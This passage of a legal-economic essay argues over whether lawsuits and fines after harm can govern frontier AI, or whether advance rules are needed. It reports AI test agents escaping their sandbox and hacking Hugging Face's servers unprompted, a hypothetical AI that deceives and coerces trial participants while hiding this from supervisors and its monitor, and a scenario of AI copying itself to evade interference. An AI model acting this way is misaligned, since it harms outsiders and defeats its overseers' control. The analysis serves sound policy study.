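# Why correcting AI harms after the fact may be too late: the case for acting before loss of control over advanced AI

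## Background: how law deals with harm, and what losing control of an AI system would mean

Law can deal with a dangerous activity by setting rules for how people conduct it, or by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Both approaches apply to nuclear power, aviation and food production. People disagree about whether frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, need binding rules before any harm occurs. Much of the disagreement concerns the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. There might be nobody able to pay and no way to undo the damage by the time a court heard such a case.

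A limited version of the problem has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, meaning they pursued long tasks by themselves, writing and running code as they went. They had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in the company's own infrastructure, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this, and they were largely looking for answers to the test.

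Before the break-in, California already had a statute against hacking and SB 53, a 2025 act that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state. But SB 53 leaves the design of those protocols to the companies (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*), so it did not specify how OpenAI should build a sandbox. The state later said that the break-in did not meet the act's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The remaining legal route is through the courts.

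### When law can act

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes three points at which the law can put pressure on a developer. A rule can require precautions, such as a test before release or a licence to train a model. If the company breaks the rule, an authority can impose a fine or, in egregious cases, bring a criminal charge. Once somebody has suffered harm, a court can order the company to pay damages.

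In the July case, a rule might have banned running a model with strong hacking skills, under reduced safeguards, on any machine with a route to the internet. An inspector who found such a route in June could have fined OpenAI immediately, before Hugging Face was harmed. Hugging Face could sue for its clean-up costs only after the break-in, because a lawsuit requires someone to have been harmed.

Lawyers call the early measures *ex ante* (before the fact) and the late ones *ex post* (after it), but they differ on which event divides the two. Van der Merwe and colleagues call a regulator's fine ex post because it follows the breach. The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, counts everything after the regulated activity begins as ex post, such as everything after a drug goes on sale. To judge whether law would come too late, it is useful to draw the line at the harm itself. Ex ante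 rules then apply whether or not harm has occurred, and ex post remedies follow harm.

The argument that payment after harm cannot work applies to some fines but not others. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer that never publishes its safety protocol risks that penalty even if its models have hurt nobody, and the act creates no new liability for harm, according to the California State Senate's summary. But SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, and some of those incidents involve deaths or injuries. A company fined for failing to report one of these would pay only after people had been harmed. A legislature could also set a fine for each person injured, which would come as late as a lawsuit does and differ mainly in who gets the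 money.

Courts can also issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. The first lawsuit over the July break-in asks for one. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the suit seeks no damages. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST sued under California's law against unfair business practices, arguing that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI and the AI agents it builds from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

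Hacking is already illegal, but such an order would add a quicker sanction, because a judge can directly punish a company that defies an injunction for contempt of court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, also hopes that an injunction would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models, according to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The day before, Florida's attorney general had gone further and asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026), *Stop calling it safe*. An injunction that broad would work much like a rule made before any harm occurs, except that it would come from a judge and bind one company.

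Injunctions do not fit neatly into the scheme of three moments. Courts usually issue them after some harm or threat of harm, but their purpose is to prevent further harm. They also depend on the defendant being able to obey.

### Tort, negligence and damages

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, even without a contract between them. In the United States, judges have made most of it, case by case, and it varies from state to state. Its main rule is a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Hugging Face did not need an agreement with OpenAI to be owed this duty.

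Negligence law imposes liability only for failing to take reasonable care. To decide whether a developer was negligent, a court would look at expert opinion, what other developers do and whether the company had broken a safety statute. In 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case that roughly resembles it. Researchers checking a model's abilities ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. They suggested that the company may be liable for not guarding against this, but were cautious because courts had hardly any cases about general-purpose AI to go on.

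Under strict liability, whoever carries on an activity pays for the harm it causes, even after taking every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Before adding an activity to the list, they consider how large the danger is, how far care can reduce it, how unusual the activity is and how much it benefits society. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development might qualify, particularly if models become able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves, but they warn that courts are very reluctant to lengthen the list.

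Under either standard, the plaintiff has to trace the harm back to the defendant. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) explained why AI could make this hard. Developers want systems that find solutions no human would have thought of, and a system that keeps learning after release will behave in ways that depend on what it has encountered since. A court might treat that later experience as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the original actor from liability, and the victim would get nothing. California has since ruled out one version of this defence. Under AB 316, a state law that LASST cites against OpenAI, a company cannot escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. The company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

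A plaintiff who wins can receive two kinds of damages. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's actual losses, such as the engineers' overtime, the replaced servers, and the business of the customers who left. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant or deter others, but generally only for conduct much worse than carelessness.

### Why economists expect liability to prevent harm

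The case for tort law rests partly on compensation and partly on how the law affects what companies do before any accident. The second part depends on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that produced it. Factory smoke is the usual example. The smoke harms other people rather than the owner, so the factory produces more of it than it would if the owner had to pay for the harm.

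The same thing can happen with a risky AI test. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has a 10% chance of doing $50 million of damage to other companies, and that a better sandbox costing $1 million would reduce the chance to 4%. The expected damage would fall from $5 million to $2 million. Society would therefore save $3 million for $1 million, but a developer that never pays for the damage would spend the $1 million and save nothing.

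Liability changes the developer's sum. Write *c* for the cost of a precaution, *L* for the loss if the accident happens, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the chance of an accident without the precaution and with it. Society gains from the precaution whenever

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

A developer that must pay *L* to the victims faces the same inequality, so it has a reason to build the sandbox without an inspector telling it to. Economists say that liability "internalises" the externality. Liability also leaves the choice of precaution to the company, which usually knows more about its own sandbox than any official.

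Negligence and strict liability both lead the developer to build the sandbox in this example, but they treat the remaining 4% risk differently. Under negligence, a developer that has built the sandbox has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. Under strict liability, it still expects to pay $2 million on average, so it has to consider whether the test is worth running at all. This can discourage reckless tests, but it can also discourage useful ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI development also has positive externalities, meaning benefits to outsiders who don't pay the developer for them, and that strict liability could discourage work whose public benefits exceed its harms.

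LASST uses the economists' term in its complaint, accusing OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". The arithmetic works only if the developer expects to pay all of *L*. A company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court would award, has no reason to take into account the part it could never pay.

### Losing control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer direct it, correct it or shut it down. Scherer's article distinguishes a loss of *local* control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of *general* control, when no human can. If a trading firm cannot stop its program but the exchange can still cut it off, the firm has lost local control. If the exchange, the company that owns the servers and the government cannot stop it either, the loss is general.

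People could lose control of an AI system for ordinary reasons. Scherer lists a corrupted file, a security breach, flawed programming, and the fact that computers react faster than people. He is most interested in flawed programming because the loss of control can then follow directly from a designer's deliberate choice. He accepts that a system beyond human control might do little harm if its objectives matched the public's, but human values are very hard to write down. Scherer borrows an example from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a system whose only objective is to minimise human suffering could meet it by ending the human race. This could happen without any malice, simply because the objective failed to capture what the designers meant.

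By Scherer's definitions, the July break-in was at most a local and temporary loss of control. The agents worked outside their limits for days, but OpenAI began shutting down the test runs when a security alert exposed them, and it later locked away the model chiefly responsible. It still seems right to say that OpenAI lost control, even though it could stop the agents as soon as it knew about them, because a company cannot correct what it has not noticed. The result for Hugging Face was the same as if OpenAI had been unable to stop them.

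Official definitions of loss of control differ from Scherer's. The legislative analysis of SB 53 from September 2025, reproduced in California Compute (2025), includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its account of catastrophic risk. This is close to Scherer's local loss, because it applies even if somebody else could still shut the model down. The test for incident reports is narrower. The California State Assembly analysis counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that no human could stop would meet Scherer's definition, but it would not meet this test until someone had been hurt. SB 53 therefore contains many duties that apply before harm, but its incident-reporting trigger for loss of control applies only afterwards.

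Scherer thought that the autonomy of AI systems might make laws that apply only after harm occurs ineffective, especially where the harm would be catastrophic. He also thought that rules set in advance would be hard to apply to research that small, scattered groups could carry out unseen.

Three positions have formed since. Many researchers, lawyers and campaigners hold that the law must bind developers before control is lost, because afterwards there may be no one able to pay, no court to order payment and no way to repair the damage. Others reply that liability can still work if lawmakers and judges redesign it so that developers bear its cost before an accident. A third group would rather rely on existing law, adapting it gradually with experience, than write early rules for a technology that is still changing.

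## The case that lawsuits and fines would come too late

The argument for binding developers in advance does not require lawsuits to fail in general. Its supporters can give five reasons why lawsuits would fail for some AI disasters, including the worst ones:

1. The harm may be larger than the company responsible can pay. This covers any very large disaster, including one in which people keep control of every AI system and the courts work normally.
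2. The courts may not survive the harm. This covers only extreme disasters, such as a general loss of control or the collapse of a state.
3. Court cases take years. This covers harm of any size that spreads or repeats faster than judges can rule on it.
4. Victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm or who was responsible. This covers harm that is hidden, scattered or the work of several parties, much of it small.
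5. A general loss of control allows no second attempt, so people cannot find the right safeguards by trial and error. This covers only irreversible disasters, which people could not undo at any cost they could bear in the time available.

Fines imposed after an injury have much the same weaknesses as lawsuits, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the state either. Rejecting one premise does not require rejecting the others. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control, for example, can reject the fifth premise and still argue that no company could pay for the damage.

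### Four conditions for choosing rules over lawsuits

Economists worked out much of this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983) compared lawsuits with safety rules as ways to control accidents. He argued that the choice between them should depend on four things: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do, how likely it is to escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought the law followed these considerations fairly well in practice, since it leaves everyday accidents mainly to lawsuits and regulates serious hazards to health or the environment directly.

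Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the same ideas into a formula. Suppose a company spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and the accident would do harm *h*. Society wants the smallest total of spending and expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

The company has assets *y*, and if it does harm there is a chance *q* that it faces a suit. It therefore minimises

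*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If a suit is certain and the company can pay for everything, the two expressions match. If *q* falls below 1 or *y* falls below *h*, the company takes too little care.

Regulators in the model, by contrast, know how much harm companies could do on average but cannot tell one company from another, so they set a single standard. The safer companies then take too much care and the more dangerous ones too little. Shavell found that the law should usually combine regulation and liability when companies cannot quite pay for all the harm they cause or sometimes escape suit. The standard can then be slightly lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if companies' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough,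 no company does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing.

The model covers a single accident whose harm can be measured in money, so it leaves out delay and irreversible harm. Its four considerations still apply to frontier developers, though not all of them favour rules.

### Who knows more about the risk

Companies know more about their systems than officials, who start from whatever the companies disclose, and this favours liability over regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think tort law can adapt better to fast innovation, because a court judges each case on its facts, whereas a regulator must revise its rules before the harm appears. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that even sophisticated rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system in the real world, so the law needs better ways of responding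 afterwards.

This is a good objection to detailed rules for ordinary products, where society can absorb the harm and adjust. It is weaker against rules that use the company's own knowledge. In the 2024 consensus paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues also doubt that governments can quickly acquire the expertise to assess frontier models, so they would require developers to prove that their plans keep the risk acceptable.

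A developer's knowledge also depends on what it chooses to find out. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) studies a company that has to spend money to learn whether its product is dangerous. If a regulator could impose unlimited penalties, the company would bear all the damage and do the right amount of research. The problem is harder when the law caps liability and can penalise the company only after damage occurs. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe is in much the same position, so it gains little by investigating how likely one is. Negligence law can make matters worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies may avoid investigating or recording risks in case the records later help a plaintiff.

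Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had crossed dangerous thresholds. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its highest risk rating, in one of its models. Bilge was writing for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and others may still be doing the team's work. Still, the public benefits less from a company knowing more than outsiders about its models' risks if the company can choose how much to find out.

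Well-informed companies can also produce a bad result together. Suppose five developers estimate the chance that a new kind of model will cause a disaster, and their estimates range from 1% to 9%. Under liability, each acts on its own estimate, so the company that estimated 1% is the most likely to release its model, though its estimate may be the most mistaken. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value. They consider it a strong reason for rules that bind every company, whatever its own estimate.

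I would be wrong to treat all risks alike here.

Companies know more than outsiders about faults they can find by testing their own products. But they have little advantage in judging how likely a model more capable than any before it is to escape control, because nobody yet knows how to measure that.

### When the company cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people behave when they could not pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell's industrial example is an electricity company with $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The company may build the plant when it should not, because most of the possible loss would fall on other people, and it may then spend too little on safety. Under strict liability,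 a company with very small assets takes no care, and above that level care increases with assets.

The same reasoning applies to a much larger company. Take a developer with $100 billion and a possible disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. A $2 billion precaution would lower the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. To society the precaution is worth

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

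which is fifty times its price. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so it expects to save

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

The developer does not buy the precaution because doing so would leave it $1 billion worse off. Its calculation is correct, and it may know the risk exactly.

The company's assets would have to exceed $200 billion before the precaution paid for itself. With $200 billion, it could pay for only about 2% of the harm. It would also refuse an equally effective precaution that cost $3 billion, although society would gain from spending up to $100 billion on one.

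The example assumes strict liability, and a negligence rule can change the result. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% without the precaution and 4% with it. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the developer's expected payment from $5 billion to $4 billion. Under negligence, it could free the developer from liability, reducing the expected payment from $5 billion to zero, so the developer would be willing to spend $2 billion on it. Shavell concluded that, for this reason, limited assets weaken the incentive to take precautions less under negligence. But the developer has to expect that a court would require this particular precaution, and courts have decided hardly any cases on which it could base that expectation. The advantage also disappears for less likely disasters. If the chance without the precaution is below 2%, the developer expects to pay less than $2 billion in liability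 and would rather take the risk.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examined whether frontier developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might manage by raising more money, if the liability did not scare off their investors. These figures date from mid-2025, and Trout warned that the start-ups' finances were volatile.

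For a harm of $10 trillion, as in the example, the differences between these companies hardly matter. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so the whole industry could cover roughly a ninth of the harm. Courts also may not take everything a company has. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair.

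Trout was nevertheless surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. The standard model counts only the money a company has now, and ignores its future profits and everything its executives value besides money. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and that the race for market share matters at least as much. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article.

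If Trout is right, Shavell's arithmetic explains only part of why developers take risks. That does not help the case for lawsuits, because an executive who would ignore $80 billion set aside today is unlikely to worry about a verdict years away. The threat of a lawsuit also gives owners no additional reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy the developer, because they would lose their $100 billion whether or not a court ordered them to pay.

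Shavell considered several remedies in 1986 and found drawbacks in each. Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for its risk through premiums, but it can reduce care if the insurer cannot see how careful the company is. Requiring a minimum level of assets can shut out companies that ought to take part, a problem that *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) later examined. The quality of safety rules is limited by the authority's ability to write them, and the rules do not charge the company for the risk that remains. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has since proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for disasters too large to sue over.

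Liability alone can backfire. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the supplier of an AI model liable for accidents gives the industry a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers profits, which leaves less to invest. Liability raises total safety spending only if that spending is effective enough at reducing the cost of accidents.

### Proof, cost and delay

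A wealthy company can still escape liability if nobody can trace the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from insolvency, which earlier writers often treated as the same thing. The difference matters because the remedies differ. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explained that if injurers pay only half the time, courts can restore their incentive to take care by doubling the damages. But doubling a $10 trillion judgment gives a developer with only $100 billion no further incentive. In the example above, an even chance of escaping suit would cut the developer's expected saving from $1 billion to $500 million, and no increase in damages would restore the lost $500 million.

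Proof is already difficult when people direct the AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved. If she does, she still has to separate the developer's role from the roles of whoever modified the model and whoever used it. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer might dispute that the harm was foreseeable, and might also argue that a user who "jailbreaks" the model (gets past its safeguards) broke the chain of causation. The paper casts doubt on companies that confidently predict AI's benefits but say its harms are impossible to predict.

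OpenAI published its own account of the July break-in, which makes it easier to establish who was responsible. Bengio and colleagues fear that future systems might copy themselves across servers around the world, as computer worms do, and responsibility would then be much harder to trace. Legislators can make such cases easier to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes reforms and proposals under which courts would presume an AI system defective unless the developer showed otherwise. Difficulty of proof is therefore one of the weaker grounds for early rules, at least where victims know that an AI system harmed them.

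The cost of running each system is a weak reason to prefer lawsuits to regulation for frontier AI developers. Courts spend money only when harm has occurred, while a regulator spends it every year, but lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives. A regulator would also have only a handful of frontier developers to inspect. Even if inspections cost $500 million a year, a generous estimate, ten years of them would cost $5 billion, compared with the $100 billion that the single precaution in the example is worth. Rules for every small company that uses AI would be much harder to justify on this ground.

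Delay also weakens liability, though it is not one of Shavell's four conditions. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that several years, or even decades, often pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. Most viable claims settle first and so create no precedent. Poggi and Strulovici give the extreme example of a California court that in 2019 ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over the dangers of lead paint, which the United States had banned in 1978. The suit concerned damage from the decades before the ban.

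A company that foresees a late judgment still has some reason to take care. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, a payment of $1 billion due in ten years is worth about $386 million today. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the threat of a long court battle can change how companies behave. Delay may do more harm by leaving legal standards out of date. Courts work out what reasonable care requires by deciding cases, and a judgment about a 2026 model might arrive when developers are training something quite different.

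### No second attempt

The last premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) discussed dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects, including a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). He pointed out that human instincts and institutions developed through experience of dangers such as wild animals, wars and industrial accidents, which enough people survived to learn from. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so Bostrom argued that societies would have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them.

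Societies usually decide how strictly to regulate a danger by looking at the damage it has done so far. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this method fails completely for a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. He accepted that governments would therefore sometimes have to bear large costs while it was still unclear whether the risk was real.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, brought the argument to a wider public. He wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the critical thresholds on the way to smarter-than-human AI might not be obvious, and that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen when. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower them, but the methods must then work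 the first time on a system that is strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim than Bostrom. His point that people cannot learn from their own extinction is almost true by definition, but people might still learn enough from smaller accidents beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that lessons from weak systems will not carry over reliably to strong ones, which is a claim about how AI behaves.

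Bengio and colleagues take a position between these. They describe how an AI system with undesirable goals might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to avoid interference, until humans could no longer intervene effectively. They call such a loss of control irreversible, and they think being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They also want courts to hold developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. These positions are compatible, because lawsuits can still address harms that are not irreversible.

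### The argument in 2026

Campaigners now use the argument to call for outright bans. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, called for an international treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in June, arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in TIME in September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A warning shot, or near miss, is a limited accident that shows how a far worse one could happen, and "another" implies that there has already been at least one.

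A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly called it common sense to prevent superintelligence outright rather than expect the industry to stop gambling with humanity's future. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from US Senator Bernie Sanders's office, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

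Some people in the industry expect governments to act in time without such pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to them in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book. They cite Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that humanity would become more likely to rally as the risk grew. In their own meetings, Yudkowsky and Soares have found that people in the industry expect regulators to solve the problem, while most people in politics expect the engineers to do it. This isn't survey evidence, but it identifies one way everyone could recognise a danger and still wait.

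### How far the premises support early rules

A company may be unable to pay for the harm its AI causes even if no one loses control of the AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among start-ups that sell automated legal help. A small company can serve thousands of people cheaply, and one systematic error in its software could harm so many of them that the company's assets would cover only a fraction of the damage. A frontier developer could face the same problem on a larger scale if criminals used its model to shut down a power grid.

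Someone who thinks runaway AI is science fiction can therefore accept the $10 trillion example by imagining a different disaster. The example gives a good reason to make developers face the cost of a risk before the harm occurs, but it does not settle how. A safety rule would work, but so might compulsory insurance or a tax on expected harm, which Shavell notes does not require a company to have large assets. Society also survives most disasters of this kind, so legislators could start with a moderate rule and correct it as they learned more. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they would rather have both.

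The courts could also collapse without a runaway AI, for instance in a pandemic that terrorists started with a chatbot's help. Nobody could then sue or pay damages, and insurance would be worthless. But people would still be in charge of whatever remained, and they could write better rules afterwards.

The premise that there is no second attempt holds only if an AI system escapes everyone's control, people cannot regain it, and smaller accidents teach too little beforehand. If all this is true, the premise supports far more than insurance or a moderate rule. Aviation authorities learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, but AI regulators could not improve their rules that way if a single general loss of control would be permanent. Their rules would have to work the first time, even though the companies know more about the technology than the officials do. That is a reason for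 very wide safety margins, or for not building the system at all, and it makes Miotti's demand for a ban easier to understand. Anyone who thinks people could regain control, or would get enough warning, has much less reason to support a ban, but still has to explain who would pay the $10 trillion.

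## The case for liability that takes effect in advance

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised the objection that if an AI company has destroyed the world, "It's too late to sue." Weil agreed that nobody could collect damages after the worst disasters.

Weil replied that nobody needs to. Before any disaster, a company decides how careful to be, and what it expects to pay affects that decision. Suppose a developer knows that if its system causes a small accident, and the accident shows that the system could have caused a catastrophe, a court will make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked. The developer then has a reason to avoid the risk today. If the threat works perfectly, the small accident never happens either, and no company pays anything.

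Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responded to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had given tort law a supporting role. Weil would make it the main instrument, with strict liability for the harm AI systems do, punitive damages when an accident reveals a much larger risk, and compulsory insurance in amounts that rise with a system's capabilities. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommended similar measures but limited strict liability to some AI harms and compulsory insurance to some uses.

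A tax is less suited to AI risk than to carbon emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. AI harms are also easier to bring to court than climate harms, because they usually come from a particular system with a particular developer.

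### Paying without a finding of fault

Under negligence law, a victim usually has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Weil doubts that many victims of a misbehaving AI system could do this, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Courts also consider a narrow set of questions. When a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a driver with nothing to carry needed a heavy SUV. A court that treated AI the same way might ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have built that kind of system.

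Weil expects the law on defective products to produce much the same results, although it looks stricter. A plaintiff who challenges a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is hard if no one knows of a safe design.

Strict liability holds developers liable for harm regardless of fault, which gives them more reason to research safety. Under negligence law, a developer that follows the best established practice has met its duty, so finding a better one doesn't help it in court. Under strict liability, any new technique that prevents accidents saves the developer money. Weil thinks regulators would struggle to create this incentive because they can require known precautions but can't easily order a company to discover new ones.

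The July break-in gave the argument a concrete case. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposed adding advanced AI to the "ultrahazardous", or abnormally dangerous, activities to which American courts already apply strict liability. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, compares AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Developers themselves say that their models are quickly getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will always be imperfect, so some danger to other people's systems remains whatever precautions a company takes. Under Porcaro's rule, a victim might be able to sue both the company hosting a model and whoever was using it, and collect full damages from either.

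However, the doctrine developed around injuries and damaged property, while hacking victims mostly lose data and money. Porcaro admits that the case "isn't a slam-dunk", but thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects, and that state legislatures could act without waiting for the courts. The proposal is deliberately limited to making someone pay for future break-ins, and Porcaro doesn't present it as an answer to fears about human extinction.

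Judges probably won't adopt strict liability for AI soon. Weil thinks they could class the training and release of some AI systems as abnormally dangerous without departing far from existing law, but expects them to resist doing so for any kind of software. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker points out that California's AB 316, which stops a company from blaming its AI, does not create strict liability either. Some scholars would rather keep the existing standard, negligence. Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe's 2024 co-author, has given a qualified defence of it as the most general and flexible claim in tort law.

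Legislators have several drafts to choose from. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is close to a negligence rule. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

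A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would impose strict liability only after a catastrophe. The threshold is met if, in one event or within any 12 months, an AI system kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. This spares developers from strict liability for ordinary mishaps, but it also excludes most near misses, and it stops working once the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

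### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil's punitive damages are meant for the cases that such a threshold leaves out. Weil imagines a company that puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. Honest recruitment goes badly, so the system deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and the less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensatory damages come to $10 million, which a large company can easily pay.

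The jury then considers what else the system might have done. With wider goals or a longer time horizon, it might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage, and the people who released it could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. Suppose the jury finds that releasing it created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm was then

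0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Weil would add this to the award as punitive damages, giving each participant another $20 million. The jury has to estimate the risk as the developer should have seen it at release. By the trial, everyone knows that this accident did not become a catastrophe.

Filan asked whether juries could manage such calculations. Weil expects each side to bring experts, as in other technical cases. He thinks the awards can be rough as long as juries don't consistently lean one way, because a developer's incentives depend on the award it can expect. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which damages would grow with each item the accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds that formula arbitrary but would welcome a better one that legislators could write into a statute.

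He also argues that regulators face the same difficulty, because every safety policy rests on an estimate of the risk, made before the system has failed in a revealing way. This is a fair reply, but a jury needs a more precise estimate than a regulator does. In the drug-trial case, a $10 million test that would halve the risk is worth requiring whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% or 0.02%, because it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm at the higher estimate and $100 million at the lower. A jury would award $2 billion at the higher estimate but only $200 million at the lower, and experts on AI risk disagree by much more than a factor of ten.

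### If near misses are rare

A $2 billion award gives the developer the right incentive only if a near miss is certain to bring the risk to light. Write *q* for the chance that releasing the system leads to a near miss that somebody discovers, sues over and wins. If *q* is 10%, a developer facing a $2 billion award expects to pay only $200 million, although it has imposed $2 billion of expected harm on everyone else. To make the two match, the court has to award

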